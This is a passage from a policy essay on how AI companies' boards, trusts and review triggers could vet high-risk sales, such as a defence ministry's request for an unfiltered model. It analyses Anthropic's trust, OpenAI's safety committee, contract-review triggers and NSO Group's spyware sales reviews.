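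Consultation is less formal. When Anthropic appointed the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee, it described the trust's work as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders. An adviser can be influential, but this description does not require Anthropic to seek advice on any particular sale. The trustees have one public outlet, a commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to repeat every year. Trustees who thought the company was selling to the wrong customers could say so there, if they had learned of the sales and were free to discuss them.

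The board's safety and risk committee may be better suited to reviewing a contract. According to KSL, its members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both appear to be the trust's appointees, though loops only inferred this about Liddell. The committee's power over a sale depends on what the board delegates to it. If the board gave it full authority over high-risk sales, two people could approve or refuse the ministry's offer. If it could only advise, the rest of the board could outvote them.

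### Whether the trust can block decisions

A few days before the prospectus appeared, The Wall Street Journal described the trust as having a much stronger power. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of the Journal's article, the trust can fill the board and also block important decisions, under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. The power to block decisions would be a consent right or a halting power, and either might apply to the ministry's contract.

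Other accounts are hard to reconcile with that. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August that electing most of the board was the trust's one major formal power. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressly denies in the prospectus that the trust or its trustees have authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy. Anthropic took a similar position from the start, writing in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it did not expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

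Both descriptions could be right if the trust can block only a few structural decisions. Under the pre-listing charter, nobody could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. The Delaware Code also gives any class of stock a separate vote on a charter amendment that would adversely change that class's powers. A reporter could fairly call these vetoes over important decisions, but they protect the trust itself and don't concern customers. The Journal may also have meant that the trust can block decisions through the directors it appoints.

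It is therefore unclear whether the trust can directly veto anything like a customer contract. The prospectus should be given more weight than a newspaper's summary because Anthropic is legally liable for misstatements in it. A company whose trust could veto large contracts would also have good reason to warn investors. It seems more likely than not that the trust has no such veto. In that case, the trustees would influence the decision on the ministry's offer through four directors, who may or may not hear of it.

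### Who can override the trust

An override is a procedure that lets others remove a protective power. Anthropic's trust has had one since it began. The founding documents let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement, and the required majorities rose as the trust gained seats. Anthropic presented the override as a safeguard because the trust was an experiment that might go wrong.

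The procedure for dismantling the trust was hard to find in the charter. AI Lab Watch read the earlier charter to mean that the Class T stock would last forever unless the trust itself agreed to convert it, and said this seemed crazy. A similar reading of the September 2026 version led loops to conclude that the procedure must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at the time.

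People discussing the trust still cite thresholds of 75% and 85%, which come from the charter as it stood in 2024. At that time, the founders had no Class F share, the employees had no Class E shares and the public had no stock. The electorate has changed since then, so neither figure can be taken as the current rule.

Since the listing, the coalition that can overrule the trust seems to have changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees can now do so together. This fits with the creation of Class E, whose holders vote only on limited matters that Popular AI describes as specified protections. The most important number in the new charter is the share of employee votes needed for an override. If half is enough, the founders could probably win when employees were merely annoyed with the trustees, whereas an 80% threshold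 could let a determined minority of employees block the override.

Giving employees a say may suit decisions about sales in particular. Protests by Google staff in 2018 were the main reason the company gave up its Pentagon drone contract, and Anthropic's staff might likewise refuse to strip a trust of its powers after it blocked a sale to a government ministry. But many of them own stock, so they also stand to gain from the sale. The founders have some influence over the employees' decision too, because those who are executives decide whom the company hires.

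An override would be slower and more conspicuous than a sale. A listed American company normally has to disclose a charter amendment within days, and the press would ask why the founders of a safety-minded company were removing its safeguard. The founders seem very unlikely to go through this for one contract. Even so, trustees may avoid opposing the founders if they expect to be overridden.

### How independent the trustees are

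*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, citing the override and the unpublished details. Some of this criticism is now weaker, because the trust has filled a majority of the board seats and the ordinary stockholders who worried the critics hold less than half of the general vote. But the founders, who hold the rest, also run the company, and the trust would most need to restrain them if they wanted the ministry's money.

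Another complaint is that the trust was slow to gain its board majority. Under the earlier charter, it would do so eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, and no later than May 2027. The company had raised more than twice that amount by November 2024, yet the trust's directors did not become a majority until April 2026. The trustees may have been choosing directors carefully. The eight-month period also could not start until the board, whose own majority was at stake, made its determination.

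Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, an AI law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that this might help preserve the company's mission or might raise doubts about the trustees' independence, and he called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". When Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, joined the trust in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated that the trustees own none of its stock and are independent of its management and investors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

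A trustee gains nothing when the ministry signs, unlike the founders and most employees, which answers the charge of financial interest fairly well. It is weaker evidence that trustees think independently, because a group that picks its own successors can keep its first members' outlook for a long time, and a trustee with a one-year term needs colleagues' goodwill to stay. Morley and colleagues wrote that long-standing Anthropic stockholders with a large enough stake can go to court to enforce the trust agreement against the trustees. This power seems to apply only when trustees break the agreement, though critics first read it as a threat to the trust.

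Mowshowitz makes a different objection, that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The four trustees in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Bernanke, an economist; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who advises the government on security. None is known mainly for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher and one of the first trustees, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

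This is a serious weakness for reviewing releases. It may matter less for reviewing sales, since to assess the ministry's offer the trustees would mostly need to understand what ministries do with such tools, and Fontaine and Stubbs probably know more about that than most AI researchers. They may also be more inclined than most to trust a defence ministry.

### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

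State attorneys general in the United States supervise charities such as the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI negotiated its present structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who agreed, on conditions that OpenAI accepted, not to object when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company, whereas Anthropic's trust chooses only a majority of Anthropic's directors. Delaware's attorney general also obtained the right to be notified of significant changes to OpenAI's governance.

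OpenAI's arrangement has an outside enforcer, which Anthropic's lacks. If OpenAI ignored the conditions, an attorney general could pursue the violation without owning shares or waiting for a stockholder to notice. But attorneys general are politicians with many other concerns, and no condition requires OpenAI to send them its customer contracts.

The Foundation can dismiss the company's whole board, but the two boards have largely the same members. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. The Foundation, unlike Anthropic's trust, also has a stake in the company it oversees. It owns 26%, so refusing the ministry would cost it money that it could have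 spent on its charitable work.

The conditions address the overlap between the two boards by keeping some Foundation directors off the company's board. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), serves only on the Foundation's board. He and Christiano can attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers, so both will hear about the ministry's contract if the board discusses it. They probably won't hear about it if an executive signs it without telling the directors.

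OpenAI's conditions also include a charter rule that, on safety and security issues, directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. This rule is much stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance competing interests. Read literally, it would require OpenAI's directors to ignore the $2 billion.

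A rule may require directors to decide safety issues by the company's mission alone, without weighing stockholders' financial interests. But someone has to classify a defense ministry's offer as a safety issue, and executives who want the deal will call it a commercial matter with some safety aspects. Even if the rule applies, the mission is broad enough to justify the sale. A director could argue in good faith that the ministry's payments will fund research that benefits humanity, or that a democratic country's armed forces ought to have the best model. A court would be reluctant to second-guess either argument. The rule is still useful to a director who wants to refuse, because colleagues cannot answer that the stockholders need the revenue.

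### Is a sale to one customer a release?

The SSC can require the company to take safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Whether the committee could use this power against the ministry's contract depends partly on what "release" means.

In ordinary usage, a company "releases" a model when it first makes it available. The model in the example has been on sale for months, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it has already been released and that the ministry is simply another customer. They could also argue that the attorneys general were negotiating over dangerous models, and would have mentioned contracts if they had wanted a Foundation committee to approve them.

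The counterargument is that the ministry would receive something different from what the public received. The conditions refer to AI systems as well as models, and a model without its filters is arguably a different system, one that nobody outside the company has had. A release also need not be public, since AI companies speak of releasing a model to a few chosen organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The argument is stronger if the ministry pays for a version with further training, because that version would clearly be new.

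"Deployment" would suit the committee's purposes better than "release", because it usually means putting a system into use, which can happen one customer at a time. The conditions give the SSC oversight of the company's safety practices in developing and deploying models, so the committee has a good claim to examine how OpenAI decides which customers may have the filters removed. Its claim to stop a particular contract is weaker, because the text mentions halting only in connection with a release.

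The committee may not need to stop the contract, because it can require safety measures short of a halt. For example, it could order OpenAI to keep the filters against weapons and surveillance uses on for every customer. The ministry made removing those filters a condition of its offer, so the order would end the deal without anyone having to decide what counts as a release. OpenAI could argue that the order is really a commercial refusal, but the filters are safety measures under any interpretation.

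A company writing such a power today should state clearly what counts as a release. One added sentence in the committee's governing document could define the term to include the first time the company supplies any customer with a model whose safeguards are weaker than the public version's.

### Working around a guardian

Even clear power over sales can fail if the business's owner finds another way to sell. According to Fortune (2026), the legal scholar Jesse Fried and his co-authors warn of a "Ben & Jerry's risk", in which people appointed to guard a company's mission harm its investors and achieve the opposite of what they intended. Fried does not think OpenAI's restructuring solves this problem.

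Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to give it an independent board, whose members choose their own successors and can overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states responded by pulling their pension money out of Unilever. A year later Unilever sold the Israeli side of the business to its local licensee, who kept selling the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank. The independent board sued but failed to get an injunction, and the parties later settled.

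The guardians lost all control over that market as a result of refusing a sale, because Unilever still decided who owned the right to sell there. If a trust vetoed the ministry's contract, an AI company might similarly license the model to a defence contractor or a cloud provider, which could then sign with the ministry. A trust's consent right therefore has the same gap as the model clause unless it also covers licences and resale agreements.

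## Which sales must go to the board

The model charter clause requires five of seven directors to approve a high-risk sale, but a salesperson who thinks a sale doesn't meet the definition will sign it without asking the board. So the company also needs a review trigger that stops the sale before anyone signs it. The trigger should be broader than the clause and easier to apply, because it only has to send doubtful contracts to someone who earns nothing from closing them.

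### What can set off a review

Contract value is the simplest trigger for board review, because every contract has a price and people seldom dispute it. American arms exports use a similar trigger, and there is a large public record of how it works. The Arms Export Control Act requires the State Department to notify Congress before it approves big sales. For most countries outside a group of close allies, the thresholds are $14 million for major defence equipment and $50 million for other items.

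The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) counted 4,221 approvals below those limits for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, starting in January 2017. The count ended in late 2019, according to the Arms Control Association. Together the approvals were worth $11.2 billion, an average of about $2.7 million each. Some were for components of precision-guided munitions, while members of Congress were holding up larger sales of similar items because of civilian deaths in Yemen.

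The approvals were legal, and the inspectors did not report that anyone had split an order to stay under a limit. Small orders of dangerous things don't cost much. Price is an even worse guide to the danger of an AI sale, because serving another customer costs the seller little. The seller can charge almost anything for access, or offer a free trial, and a trial with the filters off is equally dangerous whether or not the customer pays.

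A trigger can instead depend on who the customer is or who owns it. Anthropic already barred customers in China and some other places, but companies from those places kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from those places, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. An executive put the cost at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic uses this ownership test to ban sales, but a board could use it to choose which sales to review.

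A trigger that covers indirect ownership should state how to measure it, because different methods can give different results. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a German customer. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 36% of the customer, which is below the threshold. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the customer, so a reviewer who follows control up the chain would count the customer as Chinese.

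The trigger for board review should also not depend entirely on export law. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions on listed companies to businesses at least half owned by those companies. The department suspended the change about six weeks later, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. A seller whose trigger merely referred to the government's rules would have gained an ownership test and then lost it when the department suspended the change.

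No ownership test would cover the defence ministry in the example if it belongs to a friendly democracy, so the company would need to list types of customer, such as armed forces, intelligence agencies and police.

Triggers based on what a model can do draw on the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

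Capability thresholds help determine which safeguards a model needs, and they don't vary by customer. If capability alone triggered board review, every contract for a company's main model would need review once that model passed a threshold. A trigger that combines capability with some fact about the sale would be more useful.

The wording of the trigger matters too. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. A trigger for models "rated Critical" would have missed any Astra contract signed in those 25 days, while one for models "not ruled out as Critical" would have covered them. Such doubt is likely to be common. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automating AI research,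 but admitted that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was getting harder and needed more subjective judgment than it liked.

Companies also change their thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, one of which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would also change its framework. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the company's trust, so executives there can't quietly lower a model's category by rewriting the thresholds, though they still have a large say in whether a given model meets them.

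OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted customers models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests, with access based on intended use. Its Blue tier is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Its Red tier covers authorised break-in tests and writing exploits, and customers need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model. The weakness is that OpenAI mostly has to rely on what customers say they will do, and an attacker can use the same code that a defender uses to prove a flaw is real.

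A request to change the standard terms is harder to disguise. In 2024 Anthropic described plans for "enhanced due diligence" on partners whose work required the company to adjust its usual safeguards, based on how trustworthy the partner was and how beneficial the use would be. A request for such changes is probably the best single trigger for sending the ministry's offer to the board. The ministry has to ask the company to remove the filters, a lawyer has to write that into the contract, and an engineer has to do it, so at least two people outside the sales team can notice. This trigger won't catch a dangerous customer who is happy with the standard product.

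The last kind of trigger concerns how a product is delivered. Export controls on advanced chips long focused on physical shipment, while customers could rent the same chips over the internet from data centres in third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close that gap in November. An AI company could easily leave a similar gap by reviewing every transfer of model weights but ignoring a customer who uses an unfiltered model on the seller's own servers.

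### Exact rules, broad standards and scores

Staff can apply an exact rule quickly, and an auditor can check whether they did. But anyone who knows the rule can also see how to avoid it. For example, an investor can reduce its stake to 49%, or a ministry can ask for a contract just under the dollar limit.

A broad standard doesn't set a clear threshold for review. Anthropic's scaling policy requires its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, to review "major contracts" for consistency with it. The policy gives deployment partnerships as an example but does not define "major". A busy officer could therefore skip a small contract with an alarming customer that a more conscientious one might review, and a sales executive could reasonably argue that a $20 million pilot isn't major. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU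 Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the November export rule, highlights a similar word. Under that rule, operators need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country. Unless a rule puts a number on such a word, the people who want the business will be the first to interpret it.

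Anthropic's ownership rule combines the two approaches. The 50% line settles the obvious cases, and the wider reference to control can still cover an investor who holds 49% and chooses the customer's board. This leaves some uncertainty for customers near the line, which seems acceptable because a published 50% threshold alone would be easy to evade.

Some companies use scores instead, as the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group did in assessing countries. Suppose a seller gives each deal up to ten risk points for the country's record, ten for the customer's and ten for the intended use, and reviews any deal that reaches fifteen. The ministry of a well-governed ally might get one point for the country, three for the customer and nine for wanting an unfiltered model for weapons work. Nobody would review the deal, because the low scores for country and customer keep the total at thirteen despite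 the high-risk use. Sales staff would also learn within a few months which answers keep a total below fifteen.

A country list is a score based only on the destination country. The November export rule added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there would pass them on. According to Morrison Foerster, it exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters or parent companies. Such a list inconveniences many honest buyers in the listed countries, and smugglers can avoid it by moving to another country. Scores and lists are more useful for deciding which flagged deals staff should read first than for deciding whether to read them.

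### Ways round a trigger

A customer can avoid a trigger based on price by splitting a contract, unless the company adds up everything the customer and its affiliates buy. Splitting can also defeat better triggers. For example, a ministry could sign one contract for the standard model and another for "technical support", under which the seller's engineers later adjust the model's filters. A reviewer who saw only one of the contracts might find nothing wrong.

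When a customer buys through a reseller, the AI company's contract names the reseller instead of the customer. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling their access, passing it on or building it into products for outsiders. Customers who get Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service still need OpenAI's own approval, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Anthropic's ownership bar also covers organisations that use its models through cloud services, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. A seller can insist on such terms when it writes its agreement with a cloud provider, but adding them after the provider has thousands of customers would be much harder.

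Renewals are easy to overlook because the contract may keep the same wording and may renew automatically, without anyone signing anything. A customer that signed up for a company's "latest model" in 2024 would have a far more powerful one by late 2026 under the same contract. If the company has relaxed safeguards for a customer, giving that customer a much more capable model should count as a new sale.

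A change of use after signing is harder to catch. OpenAI ties Daybreak approval to particular users, projects and models, and keeps the special access off until an administrator turns it on. If a customer wants to extend the access to a new department, someone has to request or configure it. But the same analysts on the same project could move from protecting a network to breaking into one, and only monitoring would reveal it. The seller can't monitor use on a classified network, so it has to rely on the customer's honesty and a contract term requiring the customer to report any change of use.

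Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that OpenAI considers sales of AI for defensive cybersecurity vital to its income, and that they are among the top priorities of its new head of revenue. A salesperson on commission at any such company also has a reason to write "defensive" on the form. If the customer uses the word once in a meeting, the salesperson can write it down without lying and ask nothing further.

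The company can make mislabelling a deal less tempting by having the customer sign a description of its intended use and having someone outside sales classify the deal. OpenAI does some of this for Daybreak. An outside firm, Persona, may verify the customer's business, and OpenAI then checks whether the customer is suitable. The company could also take back the commission on any deal later found to be mislabelled. This would punish careless staff as well as dishonest ones, which may be desirable.

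### Who can start a review, and when

One person's doubt should be enough to start a review. The safety officer, the general counsel, any director and any engineer whom the company tells to weaken a safeguard should each be able to start one. Sales executives may also start a review, but they shouldn't be able to close one.

Congress has a loose version of this for arms sales. The State Department informally tells the relevant committees about a sale before the formal notice, and a member with serious concerns can place a hold. The department then generally waits, though the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* notes that it doesn't have to. The sale cannot go ahead, however, if a resolution of disapproval passes both houses in time and becomes law.

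The custom broke down in May 2019, when the secretary of state certified an emergency, citing threats from Iran, and so waived congressional review of 22 sales worth about $8.1 billion. Members of Congress had holds on 15 of them, six for more than a year. Congress passed three bills to block the sales, but the president vetoed them. The State Department's inspector general found that the secretary had followed the statute, which does not define "emergency". Yet the department expected some deliveries to begin only in 2020 or later.

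An AI company that copied this system would need to set a deadline for holds, because people who want a sale get annoyed by an open-ended hold and look for a way around it. A director's hold should lead to a board decision within a week or two. The company would also need to limit any emergency exception to help that the customer needs within days, provided through access the company can switch off. That access should end automatically unless the board approves more.

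Employees also need a way to report a sale that skipped the review. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the scaling policy anonymously, and they can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets quarterly updates on the reports. The policy includes the review of major contracts, so an employee could use this channel to report a contract that went through without review.

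All this has to happen before the company signs, while it can still refuse without owing damages. After that, directors are deciding whether to break a promise and give back $2 billion, rather than simply whether to sell to the ministry.

OpenAI uses a partial alternative to review before signature. It tells customers that a contract alone does not guarantee them access to Daybreak, and it decides on access separately. If the model runs on the seller's own servers, this gives the seller nearly the same legal protection as a review before signature. But refusing a customer who has already paid is awkward, which probably prevents more refusals than legal constraints do.

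### How many cases reach the board

This example uses invented but plausible numbers to show how much work a trigger creates. Suppose an AI company signs 10,000 contracts a year, of which 40 are high-risk. Its trigger catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,960. Safety staff then screen the flagged contracts, keeping 95% of the high-risk ones and discarding 80% of the false alarms.

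| Contracts left | High-risk | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |
| After the trigger | 36 | 199 | 235 |
| After the staff screen | 34 | 40 | 74 |

Without the screen, the directors would get almost one case every working day, and more than five in six would be harmless. Part-time directors would soon approve cases by habit. At two hours a case, reading them all would take each director 470 hours a year, while most outside directors spend a few hundred hours a year on all their work for a company.

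With the screen, the board gets 74 cases a year, about six a month, and nearly half are high-risk sales. Reviewing them would still take each director 148 hours a year, which is a lot for people with other jobs. A committee of two or three directors could read all the cases and decide which ones meet the charter's definition. The full board would then vote on only about 34 a year, or three a month, which would fit into a regular call. If the board met only once a quarter, it would face eight or nine high-risk sales at each meeting, customers would wait up to three months for a decision, and management would have a good argument for abolishing the rule.

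About six high-risk sales a year go through without any director seeing them. The trigger misses four, and the staff discard about two. The discarded two are fairly easy to find because they are among only 161 discarded cases, which a second person could reread in a few weeks. The other four are among 9,765 contracts that the trigger never flagged, and an auditor who picked 500 of these at random would have less than a one-in-five chance of finding even one. It would be better to search among government customers, resellers and contracts with later amendments, where a disguised deal is likely to be.

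Loosening the trigger would mostly add false alarms. If it caught 95% of high-risk sales but wrongly flagged 4% of the others, the board would have about 116 cases to read instead of 74, and only two of the added cases would be high-risk. That might be worthwhile if a single bad sale could be catastrophic, but the directors would read each case less carefully.

The calculation also treats the misses as random, which they wouldn't be. Sales staff and customers have the most reason to disguise the deals that a board would refuse, so the six that get through could easily include the worst of the forty.

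### A trigger for the ministry's offer

For the company in the example, the trigger could read as follows.

> (a) No one may sign, renew or change a Flagged Agreement until the safety officer has cleared it in writing or the board has approved it. The safety officer must send the board any agreement that may be a High-Risk Sale. (b) An agreement is a Flagged Agreement if it gives anyone a model that the Company has not ruled out of its two highest risk categories, and (i) a filter setting, contract term or further training makes the model less restricted than the public version, (ii) the Company cannot monitor its use, or (iii) the customer is, is controlled by, or is buying for a military, intelligence or police body. (c) Price is irrelevant, and agreements serving the same end user count as one. (d) A new end user, use, model or place of delivery counts as a change. (e) The safety officer,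 the general counsel, any director and any employee who would carry out the agreement may start a review. No one whose pay depends on the sale may decide whether paragraph (b) applies.

Stated openly, the offer meets paragraph (b) on two grounds, because the customer is a military body and wants the filters removed. The ministry and an eager sales team could try to disguise it in at least three ways.

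They could begin with a $20 million pilot on standard terms and sign a separate support contract a month later, under which the seller's engineers switch off the filters. The trigger covers both contracts. The pilot goes to the safety officer because the customer is a ministry, and she may reasonably clear it. The support contract supplies no model, but it serves the same end user, so it counts as a change to the pilot under paragraph (c) and she has to review the deal again. If the sales team doesn't tell her about it, the engineer who is told to switch off the filters can.

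The ministry could also buy through a contractor, such as a private software firm that asks for relaxed cyber filters to test its clients' networks and doesn't mention that the ministry is its only client. An ownership check wouldn't reveal the link, because the firm's owners are ordinary investors. The deal would still go to the safety officer, because any request for relaxed filters does, whoever the customer is. But she sees many security firms, and she may clear this one unless she asks for a list of its clients. If the firm buys through a cloud provider, she will hear of the deal only if the provider's agreement requires the seller's approval.

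The hardest version to catch involves a custom model. A civilian science agency that shares researchers with the ministry buys the model on standard terms and pays the company to train it further on the agency's papers. Nobody asks for weaker safeguards, but further training can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, so the custom model may answer weapons questions that the public version would refuse. Paragraph (b) covers training, but the custom model doesn't exist when the agency signs, so it can't be compared with the public version and the sale would probably go through without review. To catch it, the company would have to test every custom model against the public version before delivery, and write into the contract that any model that fails goes to the board first.

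## What existing sales reviews have approved and refused

The model trigger would send the ministry's offer to people who can refuse it. It is hard to find out how often such people refuse sales, because companies seldom publish the deals they turn down and rejected customers have little reason to. No AI company seems to have published a case in which its directors voted against selling to a particular customer. The closest evidence comes from a spyware maker, a police equipment maker, and several decisions at Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, some of which concerned releases more than sales.

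| Review | Who reviewed | Binding? | What it refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSO Group's spyware sales | Executives and the owner's representatives | Yes | About 10–15% of proposed deals, at all stages of review (company figures) |
| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses | Specialist staff | Unclear | Some applications, number unknown (company statement) |
| Microsoft's Israeli inquiry | Executives and an outside law firm | Yes | Some services to one military unit |
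| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board | The two companies | In principle | No refusal publicly known |
| Axon's ethics board | Outside experts | No | One drone trial, by 8 votes to 4 |
| Anthropic's Mythos decision | Apparently management, encouraged by trustees | Yes | General release of the model |

### NSO's veto over spyware sales

NSO Group makes Pegasus, spyware that lets a government secretly read the contents of a mobile phone. It sells Pegasus only to state agencies, so nearly every contract is a high-risk sale. In April 2020 it adopted a written procedure for reviewing these sales, which it described in its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021).

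A salesperson with a prospective customer applies to the compliance team, which scores the country and the deal and uses the result to decide how deeply to investigate. The general counsel sets the final risk rating, and a management committee of three executives decides on the sale. The deal goes up to a committee appointed by the board if the rating is high, or if the three executives disagree or think it needs more attention. The board-appointed committee can veto the sale, delay it or attach conditions, much as a board can under the model clause.

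The committee had strong powers, but in June 2021 its five members all came from NSO or Novalpina Capital, the investment firm that then managed NSO for its investors. They were NSO's chief executive, executive chairman and general counsel, and two men from Novalpina, one of whom chaired the committee and acted as its independent adviser. A simple majority of those present could decide. The Jerusalem Post thought the rules might let the general counsel or the Novalpina members veto or slow a deal. The general counsel could certainly slow one, because if he disagreed with the other two executives, the deal went to the full committee. But he had only one of the five votes there, and the three company officials could outvote the two Novalpina members. By 2023 the Novalpina members had gone, and the one independent director was Yuval Karniel, a media law expert whom NSO had listed in 2021 among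 its outside advisers.

All the figures on refusals come from NSO. It reported rejecting about 15% of potential new Pegasus deals on human rights grounds between May 2020 and April 2021, and more than $300 million of business up to the date of that report. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) gives its rejections since 2021 as about 10% of new opportunities and roughly 35% of the value of the deals submitted.

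If both percentages describe the same deals, the average rejected deal was almost five times as large as the average approved deal, which would mean the reviewers gave up some very attractive business. But the only value for an unsigned deal is the one the salesperson wrote on the application, and no outsider can check it. NSO also didn't separate the committee's vetoes from refusals at lower levels, so the committee may have vetoed dozens of sales or none. The percentages may also leave out the worst prospects, because NSO kept a list of countries, 58 by 2023, and told staff not to bring the executives any business from them.

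The published numbers have since shrunk. According to TechCrunch's *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*, NSO reported rejecting more than $20 million of new business in 2024 and gave fewer details in its report on 2025. A fall in rejections could mean that reviewers had become more lenient, that sales staff had stopped proposing deals they expected to be rejected, or that fewer customers were trying to buy.

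### What NSO's customers did with Pegasus

In July 2021, less than three weeks after NSO published its first report, a group of news organisations began publishing an investigation of its customers. Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group* explains that more than 80 journalists worked from a leak of over 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's clients had selected for surveillance, and documented misuse in several countries. NSO's report had said that allegations of misuse came to less than 0.5% of the instances in which customers used Pegasus. Allegations are a poor measure of misuse because most people whose phones a government secretly reads never find out.

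The leak is an imperfect test of the committee because some of the abuse happened before NSO had its procedure, including the hacking of Jamal Khashoggi's fiancée a few days after his murder in 2018. But the procedure also covered renewals, and NSO reported in 2023 that it repeated its checks on each customer at least once a year. The reviewers therefore had several chances to reconsider customers NSO had signed before the procedure existed.

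NSO learned about misuse mostly from outsiders. Between January 2021 and the end of 2023, it received 39 reports through its external whistleblowing channels, the press and civil society groups. It opened 19 investigations and ended its dealings with six customers. In November 2024, according to a TechCrunch headline listed by the digital rights organisation Access Now, unsealed court documents showed NSO admitting that it had cut off ten customers for abusing Pegasus. That broadly matches the company's published counts and makes them somewhat more believable. Ten is also a lot for a company that had 60 customers in 2021 and 56 in 2023.

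The investigations had an obvious weakness in that they relied on the customer's cooperation. Human Rights Watch (2022), one of whose employees was a target, cited a letter NSO had sent a United Nations expert in June 2020. In it, NSO claimed that it monitored everyone who used its technology, but admitted that without the customer's cooperation it could see only metadata, which was not enough to tell whether misuse had occurred. A government that had spied on a journalist could therefore frustrate the inquiry by refusing to help, although NSO said it could terminate a contract for that.

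NSO may have been more involved in the spying than it admitted. It said in both reports that it did not operate Pegasus. Kirchgaessner (2024), in *NSO Group’s alleged operation of spyware exposes more direct link*, reported that NSO employees said in sworn depositions from a lawsuit by WhatsApp that the company, not its customers, installs the software and extracts the data. Ron Deibert, who directs the research group Citizen Lab, has called NSO's pledges of responsibility "little more than theatre". That may be too harsh if the company really gave up hundreds of millions of dollars, but the evidence for that comes from NSO itself.

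The firmest refusal on record at NSO came from an owner. In 2021 the investors behind Novalpina replaced it with Berkeley Research Group (BRG), a consulting firm, which opposed further sales to "elevated risk" customers without a fuller review. According to Al-Monitor (2022), lawyers for NSO's creditors complained in December 2021 that BRG's "blunt-instrument approach" had worsened the company's cash shortage. BRG's lawyers replied that the creditors wanted it to "blindly sanction" the sales. Court papers described in Ynetnews' *Court battle erupts over future of spytech firm NSO* suggest that the creditors were pushing NSO to keep selling to elevated-risk countries to maintain its revenue. NSO's chief executive sat on the committee that was supposed to judge whether these sales were safe. According to Gizmodo's account of Financial Times reporting, he told the creditors that BRG's decision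 had hurt the company financially.

### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team

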